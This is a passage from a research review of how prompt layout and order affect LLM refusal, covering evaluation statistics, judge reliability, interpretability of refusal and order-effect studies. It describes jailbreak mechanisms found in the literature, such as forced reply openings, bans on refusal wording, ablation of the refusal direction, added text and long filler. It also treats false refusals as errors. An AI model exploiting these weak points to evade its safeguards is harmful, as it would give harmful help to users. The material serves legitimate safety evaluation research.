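| Layout A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Layout B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.17 | 0.56 |

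Layout B lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests by 20 percentage points. It also lowers false refusals from 20% to 5%, and d' hardly changes, so the model has become more willing to answer but no worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A study that tested only harmful requests would find just the first change, and layout B would appear to have damaged the model's safety. Whether the change is acceptable depends on how much harm the extra answers could do. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied this method to 13 models and found that system prompts mainly shifted c, the measure of response bias.

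The method assumes that the model's evidence of harm is normally distributed for each kind of request, with the same spread for both. It also fails when a refusal rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. With this correction, a model that refuses all of 30 harmful requests gets a z(H) of 2.14, while one that refuses all of 300 gets 2.94. Sensitivities from test sets of very different sizes are therefore hard to compare. Gupta and Tanwisuth had 850 requests for each of their ten open models but only 28 to 30 for each of the three proprietary ones, so they also ran analyses on matched requests.

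Safe partial answers, which GPT-5's training encourages, also count as failures to refuse. A study should therefore report the attack success rate (ASR) alongside d' and c.

### Errors by the judge

All these calculations depend on correct labels. Early studies often counted an attack as successful if the response lacked typical refusal phrases. Souly and colleagues compared this phrase matching with human scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1, for 1,361 responses from 2023 and 2024 models. Phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average. It also tended to rank the 17 jailbreak methods in the wrong order, and its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking.

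The main reason was empty compliance, in which a model does not refuse but gives nothing useful. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and got mostly vague or incoherent answers. Their own judge is a model that decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1, the score is

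score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A response that agrees to help but contains nothing specific or convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal. The judge that scores this way overstated success by only 0.01. Similarly, a model may answer a multiple-choice prompt with a single letter, which Chen and colleagues did not count as harmful help in *When Choices Become Risks*.

Model judges still differ considerably. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six of them on the same 400 human-labelled responses, using one underlying model for the five that needed one. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of real successes a judge finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct, ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. On a second set that contained no outright refusals, the weakest judge was wrong about more than a third of the responses it called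 successful. The best judges broke the decision into parts. One of them, JADES, was introduced in the same paper as the 400 responses, but it also ranked first on the second set.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and is much more pessimistic, concluding that judges do little better than chance. However, the researchers sent a response for labelling only if another judge had flagged it as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which judges get right most easily. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged responses (22%) harmful. The result is a serious reason to doubt judges on borderline responses and in methods that generate thousands of answers until a judge flags one, but it does not mean that a judge is at chance on an ordinary mixture of refusals and answers.

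For a study of layout, a judge whose errors differ between layouts is worse than one that makes the same errors everywhere. Let t be the share of harmful answers that a judge catches, f the share of other responses that it wrongly flags, and r the true success rate. On average the judge will report

ASR = t · r + f · (1 − r)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true rate is 0.50. The judge labels 80% of responses correctly for both, but its labels give a rate of 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. These figures imply that t is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. The same can happen with one model and two layouts, and the 14-point gap would then look like an effect of layout.

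A prompt's layout often affects the form of the answer, which can affect how an automated judge scores it. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a model rewrite 100 responses as bullet points, news and stories. Human labels stayed almost identical. The judge from HarmBench, a widely used safety test, missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they read like stories. Llama Guard 3, another judge, missed slightly fewer than before but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. A layout that encourages storytelling could therefore look safer or more dangerous depending on the judge.

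The best control is to have people label a sample of responses from each layout without knowing which layout produced them. The researcher can then estimate t and f separately for each layout and correct the reported rate:

r = (ASR − f) / (t − f)

In the example above, this gives 0.50 both times.

Refusal is easier to label than harmful help. In a human check of 185 responses, the two judges that Zhou and colleagues used matched the human label for refusal on 182 and 183 responses, and for harmful help on 178 and 177. Differences between conditions may depend less on the choice of judge than the rates do. In their pilot, switching judges raised the overall share of harmful answers from 6.4% to 17.4%, while the difference between two conditions fell only from 11.5 to 9.9 points.

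A judge cannot correct for badly chosen requests. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from the set by Chu and colleagues. They found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers the last two is behaving properly, but Chu and colleagues count both answers as successful attacks.

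### Variation between samples

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and a number called the seed determines the random draws. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how much this randomness affects refusal. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each responded to 876 harmful prompts 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five seeds. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got more than one label.

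Most of the instability involved borderline requests. A closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. 89.3% of copyright requests were unstable, but no self-harm requests were. Counting partial help as refusal, instead of as a separate third label, reduced the average share of prompts with changing labels from 24.9% to 11.4%.

Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, between 5% and 12% of prompts changed label from one seed to another. Some of this variation came from tiny numerical differences in the hardware, and some from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels to the responses for nine of those prompts.

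For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts. Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. These figures come from small models and direct requests, and the leading models of late 2026 may be either more or less stable.

In the paired example, 38 of 200 requests (19%) got different results in the two layouts. Because of this variation, some of those results might have changed even if the layout had stayed the same, so the team can't assume that layout caused all 38 changes. The team can check by sending the requests in layout A twice and counting how many results differ. Random changes go in both directions about equally often, so they add noise to the 11-point difference but don't create it.

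Sampling several responses per request reduces noise but does not add independent requests. In *SameFact*, Chen and colleagues ran each condition several times and treated the matched pair as the unit of analysis. They calculated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole pairs at random, keeping each pair's responses together. Published results do not always make the unit clear. Kaur points to the report on Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, which gives four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figure is the share of prompts with a harmful response, and readers cannot work out what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

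### What a benchmark result can establish

If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. Kaur calculates this bound in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, assuming that the trials are roughly independent.

A clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. It would happen only 0.5% of the time if the true harm rate were 1%, but 59.4% of the time if the rate were 0.1%. To keep that chance below 5%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, about 3,000 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%.

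Kaur also compares how well a clean result and a single harmful answer distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate. With 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence if the given rate is above about 0.13%, and one harmful answer is stronger if it is below. At 1%, the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence. This is a useful reply to critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless, but it depends on the prompts resembling real use. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench were about three times as similar to each other as to ordinary users' messages. The benchmark prompts may be closer to real attacks, for which no large public collection exists.

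Comparing two conditions takes more data than setting a limit for one. Kaur calculates that, with separate groups of prompts, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 in each, the chance is only 22.6%. Pairing the prompts may reduce the number needed somewhat. Even with pairing, a study with 200 requests has little chance of detecting that a new layout doubles a harm rate of 0.5%, though it can detect that the layout lowers refusal from 85% to 74%.

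## How does a model come to refuse, and where can layout interfere?

A paired comparison can show that a layout changes whether a model refuses, but not why. Some researchers look for the reason in training and test their ideas by prompting finished models. Others examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token as it processes text. Examining activations requires a model whose internals are open to outsiders, so most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

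### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict. For example, it might include a harmless-looking instruction about the reply that the model cannot follow while refusing. If the reply then begins in a way that refusals rarely do, a refusal also becomes a less plausible continuation.

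The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and answer requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' examples include translations, unusual output formats and long runs of unrelated requests.

The two explanations predict different effects of layout. Under competing objectives, layout should matter most when it adds a demand on the reply, especially on how the reply begins, and reordering the same segments should matter less. Under mismatched generalisation, any layout that is rare in safety training could make refusal less likely, even if it adds no demand. That effect should shrink once developers train on the layout.

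Mismatched generalisation also implies that a more capable model can have a weakness that a less capable one lacks, because a model can answer a request in an unusual form only if it understands that form. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that when they put harmful requests into a text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to understand them, whereas GPT-4 answered about a third and refused the rest.

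To test competing objectives, the researchers sent GPT-4 the same 32 harmful requests with an instruction and with a near-copy that should not conflict with refusing. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 7 requests when the instruction demanded a particular opening for the reply, and to 2 when the opening was neutral. It gave on-topic answers to 8 when rules excluded the usual wording of refusals, and to none when the researchers reversed the rules. By the exact form of McNemar's test, chance would produce a split of 8 to 0 less than 1% of the time. The result for openings is weaker, because chance would produce even the most favourable possible split, 5 to 0, about 6% of the time. Claude v1.3 answered none of the 32 requests with either opening.

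Wei and colleagues had no access to the companies' training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. The WildJailbreak experiments are better evidence for mismatched generalisation, because the researchers controlled the training, and the model trained only on direct requests often failed on combined prompts. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reports support for this explanation, from tests that combine techniques a model resists individually. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats both explanations as hypotheses and calls the reasons for particular failures "insufficiently understood".

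Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not solve either problem. The training method behind GPT-4 rewarded the model for staying close to its base model, even during safety training, so the method itself traded safety against plausible continuations of the text. A larger model also gains abilities that its safety training may not cover.

### The refusal direction

The activations at one token form a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues ran each of their models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

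r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

They took these averages at the chat-template markers that follow the instruction, just before the answer begins. The difference r points from the average for harmless instructions towards the average for harmful ones.

Adding r to the activations of models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters made them refuse harmless instructions. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing r made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests. The prompts stayed the same, so the change in activations must have caused the change in behaviour.

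A prompt can also weaken this signal. Arditi and colleagues found that strings that an automated search had added to the end of harmful prompts interfered with the spread of the refusal direction to later tokens.

However, something other than this single direction can also prevent a model from giving harmful help. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 79.9% without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B's default system prompt is minimal, and including it made little difference (74.8% without and 79.2% with).

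It is also hard to know what a direction represents. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory post about an open model, warns that linear directions can capture superficial features of wording or structure instead of meaning. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful and harmless instructions from different datasets, which may have differed in style as well as in harm. Their interventions show that r controls refusal, but not that it is the model's representation of harm.

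### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. They examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which comes after the closing markers. Activations at the end of the instruction mainly represented whether it was harmful, while those at the end of the input mainly represented whether the model would refuse.

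Zhao and colleagues then changed the activations along each direction. Shifting the activations for harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction could lead a model to interpret those instructions as harmful. Shifting them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm. This is causal evidence that a model can refuse an instruction it does not represent as harmful.

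Zhao and colleagues compared activations and found that some jailbreak methods weakened the refusal signal but left the model's judgment of harmfulness largely intact. *HARC* (2026) describes a broader effect, in which jailbreaks suppress both the refusal and harmfulness directions before the answer begins.

A layout could therefore lower refusal in two ways. The model might no longer recognise the request as harmful, or it might recognise the harm but not refuse. The refusal rate alone doesn't show which happened. If the model fails to recognise harm, it needs safety training on more varied prompts, but if it does recognise harm, it already contains a signal that a monitor could use. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, and it performed about as well as a separate model trained to flag unsafe prompts.

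### The end of the input

The markers between the user's text and the answer are a likely weak point. A token's activations can contain information only from that token and earlier ones, so only markers after the request can contain information about it, and they can combine it with information from the rest of the prompt. These markers are also the same for every request, which makes them an easy place for a model to learn to collect evidence of harm.

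Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested whether models rely on these markers too heavily. They used six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and paired harmful instructions with harmless ones of the same length. During the harmful run, they replaced the activations in one region of the input with those from the harmless run, then measured

effect = P(comply with replacement) − P(comply without replacement)

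where P is the probability that the model begins to comply. Replacing the activations at the closing markers had a larger effect than replacing those at the instruction itself. Since the text of the prompt did not change, this is causal evidence that these models base refusal largely on information at the markers. Leong and colleagues also found that common jailbreak methods disturb the harmfulness signal there.

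Zhao and colleagues observed that refusal of harmful requests fell considerably when they left out the closing markers. Missing markers can disrupt any reply, not just a refusal, so this result is harder to interpret than that of the replacement experiment, which keeps the chat template intact.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a strong harm signal at the assistant markers in several model families, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. When the researchers inserted the markers again partway through an answer, the activations there separated harmful from harmless cases more clearly as the answer got longer. A model can evidently contain a clear signal of harm while it continues to help. However, detecting the signal does not prove that the model uses it, so this is weaker evidence about what causes refusal than the replacement experiment.

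Layout can affect the markers even though their text never changes. In version A of the bus route prompt, the last segment before the closing statement is the news report, while in version B it is the task description, so the information the model gathers at the closing markers may differ. If the task were harmful, putting other material between it and the markers might weaken the signal, or might make no difference. None of these experiments moved a segment while keeping its words, so they make an effect of order plausible but don't measure it.

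### The start of the answer

The first few tokens of the answer are another likely weak point. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared base and safety-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 2. They found that safety training mostly changed what the models were likely to write in the first few tokens of a response and had much less effect later on. They call this shallow alignment.

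Once a response has opened with an apology, even a base model will probably continue it as a refusal. Training can therefore produce refusals by making the apology more likely, without teaching the model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. Any layout that makes another opening more likely would then reduce refusal. A multiple-choice prompt, for instance, calls for a letter where a refusal would normally begin.

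How shallow a model's alignment is depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses, up to position 128. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 9.0 with a staged method and 3.3 with standard preference training, so the standard method still had some effect deep in the response. The models with deeper suppression were also more robust when someone else supplied the first words of the answer.

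Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested how much the opening of a response matters in a model without chat training. They fixed the first tokens of each response from Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, and let it write the rest. The prompts were the 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests in XSTest. When the response began with an apology, the model refused both unsafe requests and safe ones, such as a question about stopping a computer program.

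More surprisingly, when the opening was a particular ordinary word, the share of harmful responses to unsafe requests was 0.2% with one form of punctuation and spacing and 42.4% with another. The form with the lower rate also made the base model's refusals more selective, closer to those of the chat-trained versions of Olmo.

Wang and colleagues attribute such effects to associations in the training data, but their best evidence comes from mathematics. They replaced a common opening word with "chicken" throughout part of the training data and retrained the model. Retraining raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 2.4% to 37.2% when its answers had to begin with "chicken". They did not repeat this experiment for refusal, but instead compared activations with those from training documents. Both forms of the ordinary word moved the activations towards examples of step-by-step reasoning,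 so this shift cannot explain why one form was so much safer than the other.

In this experiment the researchers wrote the start of the answer themselves. A prompt's layout can only make some openings more likely than others. Wang and colleagues separate the two effects with a standard rule of probability:

P(opening and continuation) = P(opening) × P(continuation given that opening)

Suppose a model refuses 20% of the time after one kind of opening and 95% of the time after any other. If the first kind appears in 10% of answers, the refusal rate is

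0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 87.5%

In this invented example, if a new layout makes that kind of opening appear in 50% of answers, the refusal rate falls by 30 points to 57.5%, even though the model behaves exactly as before after each opening. A small change at the start could therefore produce a large difference in refusal.

The cues also differ between models. Wang and colleagues found no opening that improved reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B, so an effect in Olmo may not appear in other models.

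### Refusal in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so whether it will refuse may not be settled by the end of the prompt. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, using four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each chain. A judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, useful compliance.

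If the prompt alone determined the outcome, answers from different chains of thought would vary no more than answers from the same chain. Suppose a prompt has two chains, and every answer from one scores 0 while every answer from the other scores 1. The standard deviation is then 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each chain, so the chain accounts for all of the variation. Fixing the chain substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003. But many prompts led to a refusal every time, and the variation in scores can't show when the refusal was determined for those prompts.

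The researchers then looked for the point in the chain where the outcome became fixed. They cut each chain after its first sentence, after its second and so on, and had the model complete it ten times from each cut. If the ten completions reach different outcomes, the outcome is not yet fixed at that point.

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared two models this way, using 32 prompts for each. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled whether the model would comply or refuse. In one case, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 completions each. The same sentences had similar effects on another model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which suggests that both models learned the association from DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined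 more gradually.

Some reasoning models may therefore have the same weak point as ordinary chat models, but at the start of the chain of thought. GPT-OSS-20B's safety training, which teaches the model to reason about safety policies, might explain why it differed, but the two models also differ in size, design and other training. The researchers also chose 32 unusual prompts, for which some chains led reliably to refusal and others reliably to compliance, so the results do not show how often the first sentence determines whether a model refuses in normal use.

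Removing a refusal direction increased compliance with harmful requests in all four models that use a chain of thought, but less reliably than in models without one. It also typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tests by a relative 5 to 30%. Refusal in these models seems harder to separate from their other abilities.

### Does attention explain compliance?

Attention lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a later one. A model contains many attention heads, and each gives every earlier token a weight. The size of these weights might seem to explain a prompt's effect. For example, a model might comply with a harmful request because a jailbreak template shifts weight away from that request.

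Leong and colleagues provide some support for an explanation based on attention. For each attention head, they measured how much weight the final input token gave to the closing markers. In some heads, the average weight was clearly higher for harmful instructions than for harmless ones, so attention had moved from the instruction to the markers when the instruction was harmful. They treat this as a sign that the models rely on the markers for refusal.

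Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea, that jailbreak templates work by attracting attention, and found evidence against it. The test is in an appendix to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, a paper mainly about training models to respond consistently to different versions of a prompt. They placed harmful requests inside several templates and ran them on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using only requests that each model refused without a template. The templates drew attention away from the request, but to the same extent whether the model complied or refused. Other measures, such as how widely each head spread its attention, did not distinguish the outcomes either.

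Differences between prompts could have hidden a pattern, so Gautam and colleagues also generated 100 responses to one prompt in one template, using three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. For two of the models, a simple classifier could predict from other activations whether a response would comply. These activations came from the first ten tokens of the response, so the classifier may partly have been detecting a refusal that had already begun. It did much worse on the third model, possibly because the outcomes were unbalanced.

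Completely switching off the output of selected attention heads made the models comply less often with jailbreak prompts that had not been used to choose the heads, while behaviour on harmless prompts stayed close to normal. Partly reducing a head's output, or shifting where it attended, had weak and inconsistent effects.

The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because they made different comparisons. Leong and colleagues measured attention to the closing markers on harmful and harmless requests, while Gautam and colleagues measured attention to the template around harmful requests, comparing those the model complied with and those it refused. A shift in attention might accompany the recognition of harm without determining whether the model refuses. The causal evidence in both papers comes from changing activations or switching off heads, and the attention measurements alone are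 correlations. A map of attention weights is therefore poor evidence that a particular layout caused a model to comply.

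## Does the order of the parts, or the way a prompt ends, change refusal?

The order of a prompt's parts can change whether a model refuses, but no order is safer on every model. The evidence is limited because few studies move ordinary sentences within a prompt without changing the words. Most add text or measure something other than refusal.

### Text before or after the request

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that only text before a request can change the activations at the request's own tokens. Text before or after the request can affect the activations at the closing markers. This gives some reason to expect the two positions to affect refusal differently, but no reason to expect that one is always safer.

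In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) added text either before or after 100 harmful requests and tested them on five open models with about 7 billion parameters. On Qwen 2.5, the attack success rate was 60% with text before the request and 45% with text after it. On Mistral, the rate was higher with text after the request (94%) than before it (71%). The other three models also had higher rates with text after the request, but the gaps of 1 to 8 points are too small to rule out chance with 100 requests.

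The researchers had prepared different text for each position, so these figures compare texts as well as positions. They then tried each text in the other position and counted a success if the model gave harmful help in either one. This raised the ASR by 0 to 16 points. A second attempt can't lower a rate counted this way, so the fair comparison would be two attempts in the same position. Still, an evaluator who tests only one position will miss some failures.

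The same experiment gives another reason to distrust explanations based on attention. When the added text came first, most layers of Llama 2 gave more weight to the request than to the added text, even when the model complied.

In an experiment by Shaib and colleagues, one template lowered refusal when it came before the request and raised it when it came after. Surrounding a request with harmless text on both sides may have little effect. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed such text from longer jailbreak prompts, and the ASR changed by at most about 10 points in any of the four models and two languages, and not always in the same direction.

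*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct test of order with ordinary language. It has 1,543 cases, each with a risky instruction and a related document or set of documents averaging 5,424 words. The researchers gave 16 models the instruction once before the document and once after it, and counted a case as safe only if both responses were safe. The models, which date from 2024 or earlier, were safe in 12.3% to 77.7% of cases. All of them scored higher when given the instructions without the documents.

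Requiring two safe responses lowers the score even if the document makes no difference, but this can't explain the largest drops. Llama 3.1 8B responded safely to 74.2% of the instructions alone. If it had been equally safe in each of the two orders, then at least

2 × 74.2% − 100% = 48.4%

of the cases would have had two safe responses. The actual figure was 13.4%, so adding the document must have made the model less safe in at least one order. The combined score can't tell us which one. A model that behaved identically in both orders could score 13.4%, and so could a model that was safe 13.4% of the time in one order and always safe in the other.

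This scoring suits a developer who wants a model to be safe wherever the instruction appears. A researcher studying the effect of order needs a separate rate for each order and the number of cases in which only one of the two responses was safe.

### The place of harmful text in a long prompt

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) varied the position of a hateful passage in a prompt without changing its wording. The team asked six models from 2023 and 2024 to translate five short passages, one hateful and four harmless, and put the hateful one in each of the five positions in turn. They repeated this with 94 hateful passages. Two people labelled every response, because automatic judges had proved unreliable when the form of the input changed.

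The position of the hateful passage had a large effect, but the pattern varied by model. Llama 3 produced a harmful translation most often when the passage was third (80.0%), and Llama 2 when it was fourth (51.1%). Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo did so least often when it was last. This would fit the evidence that information about harm collects at the closing markers, since the last passage is nearest to them if the task description comes first.

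Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced fewer harmful translations when the passage was in the middle than when it was at the beginning. The people who checked the responses found that these models had skipped the middle passages rather than refused to translate them. Counting only harmful output would not have distinguished these omissions from refusals.

Chu, Qu and colleagues count any translation of the hateful passage as a failure because they think a professional translator should decline such work. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* instead counts a refusal to translate sensitive text as the error. The effect of position is the same under both views, but whether the middle is the worst or best place for the passage depends on which view is right.

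The amount of harmful text matters too. In another test, the team increased the hateful share of ten passages from 10% to 100%, and the rate of harmful responses fell by 29 to 49 percentage points in the four models with stronger safeguards. But the hateful passages always came first, so adding more of them also extended them into the middle and end of the prompt. Some of the fall could come from this change in position.

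The position of harmful text in a prompt may also affect how easily models find it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters numbered lists of sentences, mostly 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and asked which sentences were harmful. The models generally found harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning of a list, although in longer lists they sometimes did about as well in the middle. They missed more harmful sentences as the lists grew.

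These results don't fully match the translation experiment, where the last position led to the fewest harmful responses in two models, but the tasks differ. In the detection task, the model is explicitly told to report harmful sentences. In translation, it has to detect the harm and then stop translating, so a model that detects harm well at the beginning of a prompt may still not refuse there.

In much longer prompts, a model may also lose track of its task. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four AI agents harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of filler, and in one case up to 800,000. With random filler after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, so some of the extra refusals may have had little to do with safety. At 800,000 tokens,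 the model refused less than at 200,000 and was even less capable.

Grok 4 Fast changed in the opposite direction, refusing about 80% of the harmful tasks without filler and far fewer with 200,000 tokens of it. The paper's abstract gives the lower rate as about 10%, but the main text gives it as about half the original level. By that point the agent could not complete the harmless tasks either, so the lower refusal rate did not mean more harmful help. The other two models changed less. GPT-5 kept a very high refusal rate throughout, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less with moderate filler and more as it approached its input limit.

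Hadeliya and colleagues measured how much of each harmful task agents completed when filler came before or after the task. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast got worse more slowly when the filler came first, which put the task close to the reply. Filler after a task could therefore look like a safety measure when it only makes the agent less competent. Some agents also refused only after they had begun using tools, which is worse than refusing at the start because the first steps may already do harm.

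Long context alone has less effect on newer models when the harmful request is stated explicitly. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that the average safety rate of 15 models on such requests fell only from 100% to 95% as the context grew to 64,000 tokens, though one model's rate fell to 55%.

### Where to put safety instructions

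Developers often put rules about refusal in the system prompt, because training teaches models to treat system text as authoritative. The best available comparison gives no general reason to prefer the system prompt or the user's turn, though it tested ordinary rules for writing an essay rather than rules about refusal.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models the same block of rules either in the system prompt or in the user's turn, ahead of the essay task. With 160 rules, putting them in the user's turn improved adherence by 6.6 percentage points on Claude Haiku and 5.1 on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. It reduced adherence by 8.7 points on Gemini Flash and 1.8 on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, and made no clear difference on Sonnet 5. In four of the five models, placement mattered more than the format of the rules.

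The number of rules a model could handle also depended on where they were placed. The paper estimates that Gemini Flash's adherence starts to fall at about 82 rules in the system prompt but at only 46 in the user's turn. For Claude Haiku, the estimate was slightly higher in the user's turn, at 104 rules compared with 98 in the system prompt.

Safety rules may behave differently, because developers train models specifically on refusal and a prompt rarely contains 160 safety rules. The result still makes it risky to assume that a rule will work equally well after a developer moves it, or that a position that works for one model will work for another from the same company.

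A direct test of order would keep the request the same and change only where the refusal instruction appears. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) uses this design for models that answer questions about images. It places each of three refusal instructions before or after the same harmless question and adds a condition with no instruction, for a total of seven conditions. One instruction tells the model to refuse only harmful requests, so any safety refusal under it is a false refusal. The same design would work for harmful text requests if a researcher added a harmless set for comparison.

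Telling a model to check for harm before it starts a task can make it much less likely to produce harmful output. In the translation experiments by Chu, Qu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced harmful translations in every case with a normal prompt and in 27.7% of cases when the prompt asked for a safety check first. With the check, the rate was below 5% in each of the other five models. Every model acted in line with its own verdict on the text more than 93.5% of the time.

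The team concludes that these models could recognise the harm but didn't always use that ability. The experiment doesn't show whether the order of the steps mattered, because it compared prompts with an instruction to check the text before translating it only to prompts with no such instruction. Checking after the translation might have worked as well, or might have come too late. Most of these models are also more than two years old, and some newer ones reason before they answer without being told to.

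### A larger request before a smaller one

In social psychology, the door-in-the-face technique means making a large request, getting a refusal, and then asking for something smaller. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who received only the smaller one. Later research has found that the effect in people is reliable but small.

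*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The main experiment used 60 questions, each asking the model to name one institution of a certain kind that, in its opinion, deserved a particular criticism. The models received each question both directly and after a larger request to rank every such institution, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. The model's refusal of the larger request stayed in the conversation, and the smaller question then followed in the same words as when asked directly.

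The first of two further controls began with a harmless factual question on the same topic, which the model answered. The second began with a large request on an unrelated topic, which the model refused. Each model received every question ten times in each condition, and an answer counted as compliance only if two judges agreed that it was.

| Model | Compliance when asked directly | After a harmless question | After the refused larger request | Change from asking directly, in points |
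|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

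The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance, but the other seven remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Jordan had selected the 60 questions because Opus 5 sometimes refused them, which could have favoured that model. However, the direct rates in the table come from new responses, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a similar direct rate to Opus 5, changed in the opposite direction.

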